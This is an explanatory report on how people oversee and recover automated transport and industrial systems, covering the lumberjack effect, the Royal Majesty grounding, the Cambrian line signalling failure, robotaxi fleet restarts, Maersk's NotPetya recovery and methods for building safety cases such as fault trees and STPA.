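These effects suggest that the more work a system does, the worse people will cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the systems in each experiment by their degree of automation. More automation went with better performance while the system worked (an average correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). More automation also went with lower situational awareness (−0.29).

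The harm seemed greatest when the automation chose the action as well as analysing information. Among experiments with this kind of automation, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them had measured it. Most of the 18 experiments also used students, who had no professional skill to rely on.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, a group that included three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the scenario and measurements were too weak to contradict the idea. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their doubts in *The Harder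 They Fall?* (2020).

Results from partly automated cars are also mixed. Some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often, while others did not, according to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). The lumberjack effect is therefore well supported for novices doing laboratory tasks but uncertain for trained staff. A company would have to test its own operators to know how they would cope.

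### The *Royal Majesty*, 10 June 1995

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, carrying 1,509 people, ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose antenna cable.

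The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June. Within an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna began to separate, and by 1:12 p.m. the receiver had permanently lost the satellite signal. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west.

The receiver chirped for one second and showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the officers' main console. The receiver had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not used it. It also marked its data as invalid, but the designers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The map on the console kept showing the ship on course.

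The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own dead reckoning by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver had switched modes, both positions came from the same compass and speed data, so they matched. The ship's other radio navigation receiver, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the grounding, but the autopilot could not compare the two receivers.

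For the next 29 hours, the officers had little to warn them except the small letters and the second receiver. Clearer clues appeared on the final evening.

| Time on 10 June | Clue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | Radar shows a buoy where the officers expect the one at the entrance to the shipping lane. It is probably another buoy, 15 nautical miles from the right one. | The chief officer cannot see it in the sun's glare but accepts it. |
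| From about 8:30 p.m. | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights that ships in the lane cannot normally see. | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing. |
| By 9:45 p.m. | The second officer has not seen the next buoy. | He tells the master that he has. |
| Soon after 10:10 p.m. | A lookout reports blue and white water straight ahead. | The second officer again does nothing. |
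| 10:20 p.m. | The ship veers sharply. | The second officer takes the wheel, and the master runs to the bridge. |
| 10:25 p.m. | The ship runs aground. | |

The second officer explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track and that the radar might have missed the buoy. The NTSB concluded that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the officers had learned from earlier faults to expect the autopilot's alarm. They had come to rely on this backup warning instead of checking the receiver.

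Over-trust explains the grounding better than fatigue or falling vigilance. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, and the officers worked four-hour watches with eight hours off. The error lasted through nine watches, and a different officer took over at the start of each. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the position from the faulty receiver. Bainbridge had warned that making operators keep a log does not ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

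The depth sounder's alarm might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding if it had been set to the usual 3 metres, but it was still at zero, the harbour setting. The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the design of the bridge equipment and the second officer's inaction. That division seems fair, because poor design hid the fault for more than a day, but the lookouts' reports on the last evening should have prompted a check whatever the map displayed.

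### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers want one pilot to fly long stretches of cruise while the other sleeps. They argue that cockpits are already highly automated and that better systems, procedures and training can make up for the absent pilot. This could reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights, which now carry extra crew so that two can stay at the controls. European guidance already allows a shorter version, in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

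The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether one pilot flying while the other rests could be as safe as two pilots flying together. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared the two arrangements in 25 scenarios, from routine radio calls to engine failure. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment examined fatigue, boredom and waking from sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator. The other tested normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator in Munich, in September 2024 according to EASA. The lone pilot's shift lasted 150 minutes, including time for the other pilot to wake up and be briefed.

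The A320 experiment produced the clearest evidence on how long periods of watching affect people. Pilots working alone had a workload that was comfortable or lower, yet 80% of crews reported high fatigue. The pilots felt bored throughout, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

In the other experiment, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this kind of cross-check.

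Waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a full crew. Earlier research found that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a rest period came before it, but few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask before losing the ability to act usefully.

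The lone pilot might also collapse. In an older simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle signs of incapacity in a fellow pilot. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could do this as quickly. Cabin crew who checked every 15 minutes would discover a collapse after 7.5 minutes on average, but cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". This does not prove that the arrangement is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned support systems, so the researchers could not judge how much those would help. The researchers also expected no clear savings unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' flying hours, which weakens the commercial case.

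The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, had already argued in a position paper that removing highly qualified people from the cockpit threatens safety, and that safety tends to suffer when economic gain becomes the main goal. Its members also have jobs to protect, but the study supports their concerns about cross-checking and incapacity. In a statement included in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots accept that the result is "not a final verdict".

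EASA has paused its work on rules for single-pilot operations. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency first wants cockpit systems that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), Airbus is expected to continue its research.

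A remote operations centre can solve part of this problem more easily than an airliner can, because adding a second person requires another salary but not another seat on an aircraft. The second person can notice when a colleague has fallen asleep or question a doubtful decision. Someone who oversees operations alone, like the chief engineer responsible for three Norwegian ships, has no colleague to do this.

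### Which remedies work

Studies support using fewer, better alerts. *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies and found that people did worse with a warning system that was right less than about 70% of the time than with no warning system. When faults are rare, most alarms are false even with good detectors, so companies need to remove weak alarms before adding new ones. After the *Royal Majesty* grounding, the NTSB recommended that critical alarms keep sounding until someone silences them, and that ships compare positions from independent receivers. Both changes would probably have exposed the fault on the first day. An alert still doesn't guarantee the right response, as the Austin operator's wrong answer about the school bus showed.

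Shorter watches help people stay vigilant. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. But someone who needs 15 minutes to understand a complex process would spend half of each watch catching up. Overlapping the watches by 15 minutes would give each person time to catch up but require 50% more staff time. Shorter watches also do little to prevent over-trust, since each new officer on the *Royal Majesty* trusted the same map.

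Regular practice has indirect support. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, simulator training. The 747 experiment indicates that practice should concentrate on diagnosis and decisions, because those skills were weaker than hand-flying. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes faced a failure their training had not covered. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has foreseen, so for extreme situations Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies instead of specific responses.

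The evidence for test events, such as a simulated fault on a controller's screen, is weaker. In the engine-monitoring experiment, people checked more carefully when the system's reliability visibly varied. No company would make its equipment less reliable for this reason, and Bainbridge warns that artificial failures would make operators distrust it. Clearly labelled drills avoid that problem but may not show how people behave when they expect nothing to happen. A button that the operator must press every few minutes, like the vigilance device in a train cab, can show that the operator is awake but not that they understand the screen.

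Leaving people some real decisions is more promising. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots in a simulated military flight. When the computer found and identified targets but left the final firing decision to the pilot, pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task than under full automation. The meta-analysis supports this, though the nuclear plant study makes the benefit less certain for experts. This approach suits a ship or a metro control room better than a large robotaxi fleet, where approving routine actions would take too many people.

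The strongest case is for designs that never need a person to take over quickly. If people need 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the cars are, training cannot enable a remote operator to prevent a collision two seconds away. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about plants in 1983. She argued that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A robotaxi that stops by itself and then calls for help follows this principle, but it still depends on its software detecting the problem. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot failed to detect one for 33 hours.

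## How service is restarted after a failure

A stopped network is usually safe. The danger returns when vehicles start moving again, because the coordinator's records may be missing, outdated or wrong. In normal service, the coordinator updates its records a little at a time, so most errors affect one vehicle. After a restart, it rebuilds them all at once, often from a single stored copy, so an error in that copy can affect every vehicle.

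### From standstill to normal service

A careful restart follows much the same order on a metro, in a port or in a robotaxi fleet:

1. **Hold traffic.** Controllers stop departures and withhold permission to move, so that positions do not change while they work.
2. **Find where everything is.** Vehicles report their positions, and staff go and look for any that cannot. On a metro, they must also make sure that no technicians or escaped passengers are still on the track.
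3. **Restore and verify the data.** Staff reload closures, speed limits and routes, then compare them with a record that did not pass through the failed equipment.
4. **Release vehicles in order.** Vehicles that block others go early, and only a few start at a time. Hundreds of vehicles reconnecting or accelerating together could overload the coordinator or the power supply.
5. **Return to normal rules.** Controllers cancel the temporary instructions at a moment that everyone involved knows about.

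Until the last step, the network may run in degraded mode, meaning reduced operation under special rules while part of the system is out of service. On a railway, a signaller might dictate permission to each driver by radio and have the driver repeat it. This keeps some trains running, but it is slow and relies on people's care instead of automatic protection. The changeover is also risky, because a train moving on spoken permission could enter a stretch of line that the restarted computer has recorded as empty.

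### The Cambrian line, 20 October 2017

A restart on the Cambrian lines in Wales went wrong at the third step. The trains have drivers, but since 2011 there have been no lineside signals. A computer at Machynlleth, the radio block centre, sends each train its permission to move and its maximum speed. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions through a separate system called GEST. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the report of the UK's rail accident investigators, gives this sequence:

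| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, shortly after 11 p.m. | The radio block centre restarts itself. |
| 11:19 p.m. | The signallers' display shows all seven temporary restrictions in place. Staff let the three waiting trains continue. |
| 20 October, from 7:17 a.m. | Three trains run over the affected line. None of their drivers reports a problem. |
| 10:02 a.m. | A fourth train runs at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth. Its driver then reports a fault with the speed display in the cab. |
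| 10:11 a.m. | A technician restarts the radio block centre, but the restrictions do not reach it. |
| 11:51 a.m. | After more failed attempts, the technician calls the supplier, Ansaldo STS. Trains are now running on verbal and written instructions. |
| 3:50 p.m. | Normal service resumes. |

Nobody was hurt. All seven speed restrictions protected level crossings where people needed more time to see a train coming. Someone who can see 200 metres along the track has 24 seconds to cross before a train at 30 km/h arrives, but 9 seconds if the train is going 80 km/h.

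The software restarted automatically because a train had requested a stretch of line that it had already released and that another train now held. The software is designed to restart when it detects such a conflict, because that is safer than continuing in a situation its programmers had not foreseen. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year, so staff knew the routine well.

Each restart erased the temporary restrictions because the radio block centre kept them in volatile memory. GEST was supposed to send them again, but this time it sent nothing, and the radio block centre treated the missing data as if there were no restrictions.

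### The thread that stopped

The GEST server's program consists of several smaller programs called threads. One communicates with the signallers' terminal and another with the radio block centre. Between them, the Operation thread passes data in both directions and compares what the signallers entered with what the radio block centre holds. RAIB reconstructed the probable failure with the help of tests on a replica:

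1. The server stored each restriction in two formats under one identity. At some point after 27 September, an identity in the database became corrupted, so the two records no longer matched.
2. The active server reset, and its standby took over and read the database. The Operation thread found no matching pair and stopped.
3. Trains still received the right speeds, because the radio block centre had its own copy of the restrictions.
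4. The restart on 19 October erased that copy. The stopped thread sent no replacement, and the terminal kept showing the restrictions from before the restart.

Watchdogs monitored the server's two outside links every half-second, but none monitored the Operation thread. The only error message appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The standby server offered little protection because it copied the active server's database, including any corrupted entries, every five seconds.

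The cause remains "probable" because staff, who had no instructions on what to save, deleted the database and overwrote event logs while restoring service. The evidence for it is still strong. During the repair, the standby server showed the same error message after copying the active server's data, and clearing the database fixed the fault. No other explanation the investigators considered matched the symptoms.

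### Why the signallers' check failed

Speed control on the line had to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the highest of four grades of dependability. GEST was designed only to SIL 2, so Ansaldo STS added a human check. After each restart, signallers had to compare the speed restrictions on the screen with a printed list before unlocking the radio block centre.

Unlike the printed list, the screen depended on GEST. The Operation thread both sent restrictions to the radio block centre and reported which ones the centre held, so when it stopped, the upload and the check failed together. The stoppage also defeated an automatic comparison that should have kept the unlock button switched off. More careful signallers would have seen the same green flags. The only visual clue was that the flags reappeared all at once instead of one by one, and nobody had asked signallers to watch for that.

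Several stages of design and approval missed this weakness:

- The written requirements never stated that the upload and the display needed separate data paths. Engineers in France wrote them for programmers in Spain, who probably did not know that the signallers' check depended on this.
- The hazard analysis recognised that a wrong display would be dangerous, but did not identify the thread that could cause one. The relevant test did not cover it either.
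- The safety argument relied on a version of GEST for a French high-speed line whose design was unfinished. That project later moved the restrictions to non-volatile memory, which survives a restart. The change would have prevented the Welsh incident, but the people approving the Cambrian system did not know about it.
- The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, asked for a full independent assessment of the French version and gave the request its most serious category. Ansaldo STS sent a review by the French railway SNCF instead, and the assessor closed the matter.
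- Network Rail, which owns the line, reviewed the documents but probably lacked the experience to challenge them in enough detail.

The missing requirement seems the most important of these, because later reviewers mostly checked the product against the documents. Nobody produced a rigorous safety case for GEST as a product, which RAIB says would probably have exposed the problem.

### Recommendations and repair

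RAIB made five recommendations. Network Rail should adopt a mandatory safety procedure for buying such software, and should collect and share lessons from software failures. Network Rail and Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo STS, should make sure staff save the relevant data before restoring service. Hitachi should review its design and checking processes, and should supply a SIL 4 solution that no longer relied on the signallers' check.

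In the meantime, staff entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent a test train to confirm that it received them. Later, they instead restarted the system a second time, checked the restart through a separate data logger, and checked daily what trains were receiving. Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator, reports that the radio block centre has stored the restrictions in non-volatile memory since May 2022, and that tests showed this eliminated the fault. The permanent repair took more than four and a half years.

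The operator of HS1, the high-speed line from London to the Channel Tunnel, told the regulator that its design avoids the problem. Its trackside signalling computers keep the restrictions when the control system restarts, and the signallers' display takes its information from those computers. If a trackside computer restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area. Trains then slow or stop when information is missing, which is a much safer default than the Cambrian line's.

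RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, concluded that digital railways need to detect their own failures and report them to the signallers. Driverless lines need this even more, because they have no driver in the cab to notice a fault. On the Cambrian line, a driver noticed the fault after three others had not reported it.

### When a stopped car may move again

A car that has reached a safe state needs a similar check before it drives off. Kröger and Brettin found that rules and standards describe in detail how a car should stop but say little about how it should leave. Their study covers privately owned automated cars, for which a remote operator would typically have to establish:

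- whether the cause of the stop has gone
- which parts of the car still work, including backups
- what is happening inside and around the car
- whether the radio link is stable and fast enough
- how the car can rejoin traffic, and whether it behaves normally once it has.

Much of this information comes from the car, so a fault in its sensors can also mislead the person clearing the car. The signallers at Machynlleth had the same difficulty.

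Rules differ on who may give clearance. EU law accepts confirmation from the car's self-checks, from an operator, or from both. ISO 23793-1 always requires confirmation from a person. Swiss operators, like German technical supervisors, review the manoeuvres that the car proposes. A German supervisor must also suggest another manoeuvre if the car requests one. Under Swiss rules, a driver on the spot must move a car that cannot leave by itself.

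Even a car in working order may be better off where it is. The table summarises the choices that Kröger and Brettin discuss.

| Where the car stands | After a fault | After reaching the edge of its operational design domain |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Try to limp to the shoulder, if the car can still do so safely. | Check immediately whether it can continue. |
| Motorway shoulder | Compare the risk of staying with that of limping to an exit. | Wait for conditions to improve, then decide whether rejoining fast traffic is worth the risk. |
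| Town or country lane | Move aside, unless the fault makes moving more dangerous. | Move slowly to the side, if that is safe outside the domain. |
| Town or country roadside | Stay and arrange collection, unless the fault has gone. | Rejoin traffic when conditions allow. |

Driving a faulty car at reduced speed has its own dangers. The communication link may drop partway, the car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to move.

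The rules include no procedure for cases where nobody can remove the cause. They also do not cover partial faults, such as a car that still drives but has lost its backup power supply. The operator may have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk, without knowing who would be liable. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of their nearly 30 causes in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people. Their work shows that the rules have a gap, but not how often operators would face this choice.

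### Which vehicle goes first

Even when a car in a fleet is fit to move, it may have no room to do so. The wait-for graph used for warehouse deadlocks also shows the order in which to release the vehicles, starting with the one that isn't waiting for any other.

Remote staff can waste most of their effort if they answer requests in order of arrival. In a line of ten stuck cars, an agent who picks one at random has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the car at the front, which has to move before the others can. Smith says that unblocking cars in the right order may be difficult if a company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, says that when the first robotaxi in a long line meets a situation it can't handle, the rest stop behind it and block the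 road.

Battery charge limits how long staff have to restart stopped cars. Suppose they clear a line of 20 cars from the front, at 10 minutes per car. They reach the fifteenth car after 140 minutes. If it has only enough charge to idle for two hours, it runs out 20 minutes before they reach it and blocks the five cars behind it.

Waymo cars faced this deadline at San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, when dozens became stuck in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 100,000 people had come to watch. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, describes a long line of stalled Waymos blocking a key connecting road. In KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026), Waymo says many cars left once the congestion cleared, but those without charge needed a tow. The company did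 not say how many had to be towed.

Many people in the area lost mobile phone service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). It is unclear whether the cars also lost their connections, but Koopman told the station that a car without communications cannot get help. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo staff and the fire department needed several hours to get into the jam and move the cars.

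The dead cars probably made the gridlock worse but did not start it. Waymo said they ran out of charge because they were already stuck, and the president of the city's Board of Supervisors called them one part of a "stew of bad things". Uber put more of the blame on Waymo, but it competes with Waymo.

Manual controls for police and firefighters could have shortened the blockage. In a letter to the state, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor cited reports that these overrides "did not work as designed" and asked for ones that do. A company also needs enough retrieval crews. During the December 2025 blackout, people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. If each retrieval took half an hour, ten crews would need more than three hours, even without traffic delays.

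### Rebuilding a lost coordinator

Recovery takes much longer when the central computers are gone. On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware, which destroyed data while posing as ransomware, spread through the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk. Greenberg (2018) reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* that it disrupted 17 of the company's 76 port terminals. Gates stopped working, and terminal staff lost the files listing what was in the containers.

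Maersk had backups of most of its servers, between three and seven days old, but it could not find a backup of its domain controllers, the servers that control who can log in and what they can use. About 150 of these around the world copied their data to one another. That protected against the loss of a few, but the malware reached them through the same network and wiped all but one. The remaining one was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Its internet link was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria and handed a hard drive to a colleague, who took it to England.

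While Maersk rebuilt its systems, staff took bookings through personal email and WhatsApp and attached paper documents to containers. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, while volume fell by only 20%. The company estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

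Those figures overstate how well manual operation works as a fallback, because most of the terminals had escaped the attack and the ships' crews could sail without the company's office network. A port with driverless vehicles would have far less to fall back on.

A restored coordinator's records are also only as recent as its last backup. If a yard moves 10,000 containers a day and the backup is three days old, up to 30,000 movements are missing. Staff must recover them from another log or survey the yard before any automated crane starts work. An offline copy of both the software and the latest movements would shorten this step considerably if staff regularly practised restoring it.

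### How long manual skills and staff last

Manual operation is possible only while people still know how to do it and the company still employs enough of them. No study cited here measures how long the skills or the staffing last after a network automates. The Boeing 747 experiment suggests that physical skills may outlast the ability to diagnose problems and decide what to do. The Cambrian technician and the supplier's engineer had to improvise their tests because the manuals did not cover the fault.

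Staff numbers are probably the tighter limit on manual operation. Running 300 port vehicles by hand around the clock would take about 1,260 drivers working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. If a port stopped hiring drivers and 10% left each year, half would be gone in less than seven years. The port may stop using vehicles with cabs even sooner. Ports of Auckland was able to abandon its automated carriers partly because it still had manual ones and people to drive them.

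According to Smith, a US federal advisory committee recommended in 2024 that planners study how losing skills and labour would affect evacuations and other emergencies. The government has since disbanded the committee. Keeping a full reserve of drivers would cancel much of the saving from automation, as NATS found when it costed extra staff for flight planning. A more realistic aim is to decide which movements must continue by hand, such as bringing passengers out of tunnels or clearing a route for ambulances, and to keep enough trained people and manual controls for those.

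## How a safety case is built and tested

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company that builds or operates the system usually writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor then looks for weaknesses. The system that lost the Cambrian line's speed restrictions had no rigorous safety case.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed its present form in the 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue outside formal logic.

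### Claim, argument, evidence and rebuttal

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the van stops within 5 metres". Evidence includes test results, calculations and service records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Writers often leave the argument out because it seems obvious, but a thousand brake tests on dry roads support a claim about winter driving only if someone can explain why wet roads make no important difference. A rebuttal, which safety engineers also call a defeater, is a reason the claim may be false even though the evidence is sound.

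In an invented example, a delivery van drives itself, but a remote driver can take it through roadworks at up to 10 mph. The control room sends the van a short "heartbeat" message ten times a second. If no heartbeat arrives for half a second, the van brakes to a stop. The company claims that losing the remote link does not cause a collision, and divides this claim into four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
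|---|---|---|
| The van detects a lost link within 0.5 seconds. | An onboard timer needs no signal from outside to expire. | 5,000 tests in which engineers cut the link |
| It then stops within 5 metres of where the link failed. | At 10 mph, it covers 2.2 metres before the timer expires and 2.5 metres while braking. | Brake tests with a full load on a wet road |
| Those 5 metres are clear. | Remote drivers must keep a longer gap than that. | Recorded gaps from 200 hours of remote driving |
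| Nothing hits the van from behind. | The contractor closes the lane behind it. | Site plans and inspections |

This case would fail if the video froze while the heartbeats continued. That can happen because the two travel as separate streams of data. The timer would then never expire, and the remote driver would steer by an old image. In two seconds the van covers 9 metres, and a worker may have stepped into its path. The 5,000 tests are still accurate, but they no longer support the main claim because the engineers cut the whole link each time, which stopped both streams together.

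The company could time-stamp every image and make the van brake if the newest one is more than 0.3 seconds old. It would then need new tests with frozen and delayed video. Alternatively, it could narrow the claim to a complete loss of the link, which would be easier to prove but would leave the danger from frozen or delayed video.

### Fault trees and System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to its causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur together, so analysts multiply their probabilities if the causes are independent. An OR gate means any one of them is enough, so analysts add the probabilities if they are small.

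For the van, the unwanted event is that it keeps driving after losing the link. This requires a lost link AND a failure to stop, and the failure to stop requires a failed timer OR failed brakes. Suppose the link drops once in 100 hours of remote driving, the timer fails 6 times in 100,000 and the brakes fail twice in 100,000:

0.01 × (0.00006 + 0.00002) = 0.0000008 per hour

That is once in 1.25 million hours. The tree also shows where to spend money, since the timer contributes three-quarters of the risk.

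The multiplication is valid only if the link and the timer fail independently. If one link loss in 100 happens because a computer crashes, and the timer runs on the same computer, the rate rises roughly 125-fold, to about once in 10,000 hours. The beta factor can represent such shared causes, but only after someone has suspected them. The frozen picture does not appear in the tree because the timer and the brakes work as designed.

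System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for this kind of problem. Its developer, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a matter of control. Leveson, in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, proposes moving the focus from making parts more reliable to keeping the whole system's behaviour within safe limits. The analysis has four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. For the van, the loss is an injury, and one hazard is that the van moves while nobody has a current view of the road.
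2. Draw the control loops. The remote driver sends commands to the van, and the van sends back pictures and its speed.
3. For each command, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Look for the causes of each unsafe command, including misleading feedback.

The third step uses four standard questions. The table applies them to the van's command to brake.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example for the van |
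|---|---|
| It is missing when needed. | The picture freezes but the heartbeats continue, so the van does not brake. |
| It causes harm when given. | The link drops on a tram crossing, and the van stops on the rails. |
| It comes too late. | The link fails repeatedly for 0.4 seconds, so the timer keeps resetting while the picture stutters. |
| It ends too soon. | The link returns, and the van releases its brakes and carries out an old command to accelerate. |

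None of these requires a broken part on the van. Two concern the last stage of reaching a safe state, which a fault tree for "fails to stop" would probably omit.

STPA produces no probabilities, so it cannot show whether the stuttering picture deserves more attention than worn brakes, or whether the van meets a numerical target. It also depends on the drawing being complete. If the analysts leave out the contractor who reopens the lane behind the van, they will not foresee a lorry hitting the van. In her presentation, Leveson describes the approach as orders of magnitude cheaper than older methods, but she developed it and is not a neutral judge.

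Using both STPA and fault trees seems better than choosing between them. STPA can find the scenarios, and fault trees can weigh the ones with measurable rates. STPA can also help engineers decide what a vehicle should monitor. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) cites work that derives monitors for data, networks and functions from the causes that STPA identifies. For the van, one such monitor would check how old the picture is.

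### Numerical targets in rail and aviation

European railways follow two standards, EN 50126 for the whole process and EN 50129 for electronic signalling. The railway first sets a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous situation such as a train receiving too high a speed limit. Engineers divide that rate among the functions that could cause the hazard. Each function's share determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

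SIL 1 covers rates from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours down to one in a million. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function must have less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. The van's original figure, once in 1.25 million hours, would fall in the SIL 2 band. With the shared computer, the van would not meet even SIL 1.

A system needs more than a calculated failure rate to qualify for a level, because that rate covers only random failures, such as a burnt-out component. Nobody can calculate a useful failure rate for a programmer's misunderstanding, so the standards also require stricter methods of design, coding and checking at higher levels.

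*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) states that EN 50129 requires a safety case for railways and ISO 26262 requires one for electronics in cars. An independent assessor reviews the railway safety case and must also be persistent. On the Cambrian line, the assessor asked for the right evidence but then accepted something weaker.

Aviation starts from the consequences of a failure. Engineers put each failure condition in a severity class, and the class sets its maximum frequency.

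| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work or a noticeably smaller safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew may be unable to cope, and a few people may die | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the risk equally among them. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. This protects against errors in the probability calculations, such as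 a false assumption that two parts fail independently.

### Staged approval at sea

The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships sets no numerical target. It asks for the level of safety expected of a conventional ship and leaves the national authority to agree with the applicant on how to judge that. The approval has five steps, which may overlap:

1. The applicant drafts a concept of operations, which describes the ship, where it will sail and what people will do, along with a first risk assessment.
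2. The authority reviews a fuller risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and machines, and a plan for testing.
3. The applicant tests the systems and the ship. Simulation should not replace full-scale trials.
4. The authority gives final approval.
5. The ship operates under whatever conditions the approval sets.

A ship can start work during the third step under a provisional certificate, which limits it to a certain area and period. The applicant should add safeguards during these tests. The risk assessment should cover both single failures and events that could affect several systems at once. The code calls for independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is higher.

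If an assumption behind the approval changes, the operator should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The code gives the example of a remote operations centre that is approved for one ship and wants to add a second. Software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can also require a new survey.

These differences partly reflect how much failure data each sector has. Signalling relays and aircraft pumps have long service records, while only a handful of crewless cargo ships exist, so a precise failure rate for such a ship would be mostly guesswork. A drawback of the maritime approach is that two national authorities could reach different decisions about the same ship.

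### UL 4600 and the UN regulation on automated driving

Road standards have adopted the safety case without setting a universal numerical limit. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard lists subjects that a case must address, including perception, maintenance, remote staff and software changes, and it warns of common mistakes. Like the rail standards, it requires an independent assessment. The company must choose and defend its own measures of acceptable safety.

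Many such cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links claims to their evidence and context, according to *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026). UL 4600 also attaches safety performance indicators to claims. These are measurements taken in service that would show if a claim or an assumption is false. For the van, one could be the number of link losses per 100 hours. If it rose from one to five, the fault tree would be wrong, even if nobody had been hurt.

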